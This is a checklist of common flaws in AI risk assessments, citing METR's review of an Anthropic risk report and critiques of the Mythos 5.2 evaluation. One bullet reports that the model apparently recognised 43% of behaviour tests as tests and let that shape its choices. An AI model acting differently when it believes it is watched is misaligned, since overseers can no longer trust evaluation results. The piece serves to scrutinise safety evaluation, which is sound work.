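- The stated range is narrower than the untested share of the threat model allows, and the assessment offers no evidence about the missing tasks. Error bars based only on repeated runs are a common cause.
- The attacker changes from one step to the next. An assessment may assume a beginner when it argues that laboratory work is hard, for example, and a lack of beginners' mistakes when it argues that a bank would notice nothing unusual.
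- A correction or trial result comes from an older model, and nobody has repeated even part of the test.
- Missing answers count as reassuring ones. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.
- The conclusion needs evidence that the assessment doesn't contain. METR agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence. From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.
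- The assessment names a source of error without giving its direction or size. In 43% of the behaviour tests that Anthropic examined for Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. A LessWrong contributor, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour.
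- No result would have changed the conclusion. In an exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model to plan difficult research, and no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.
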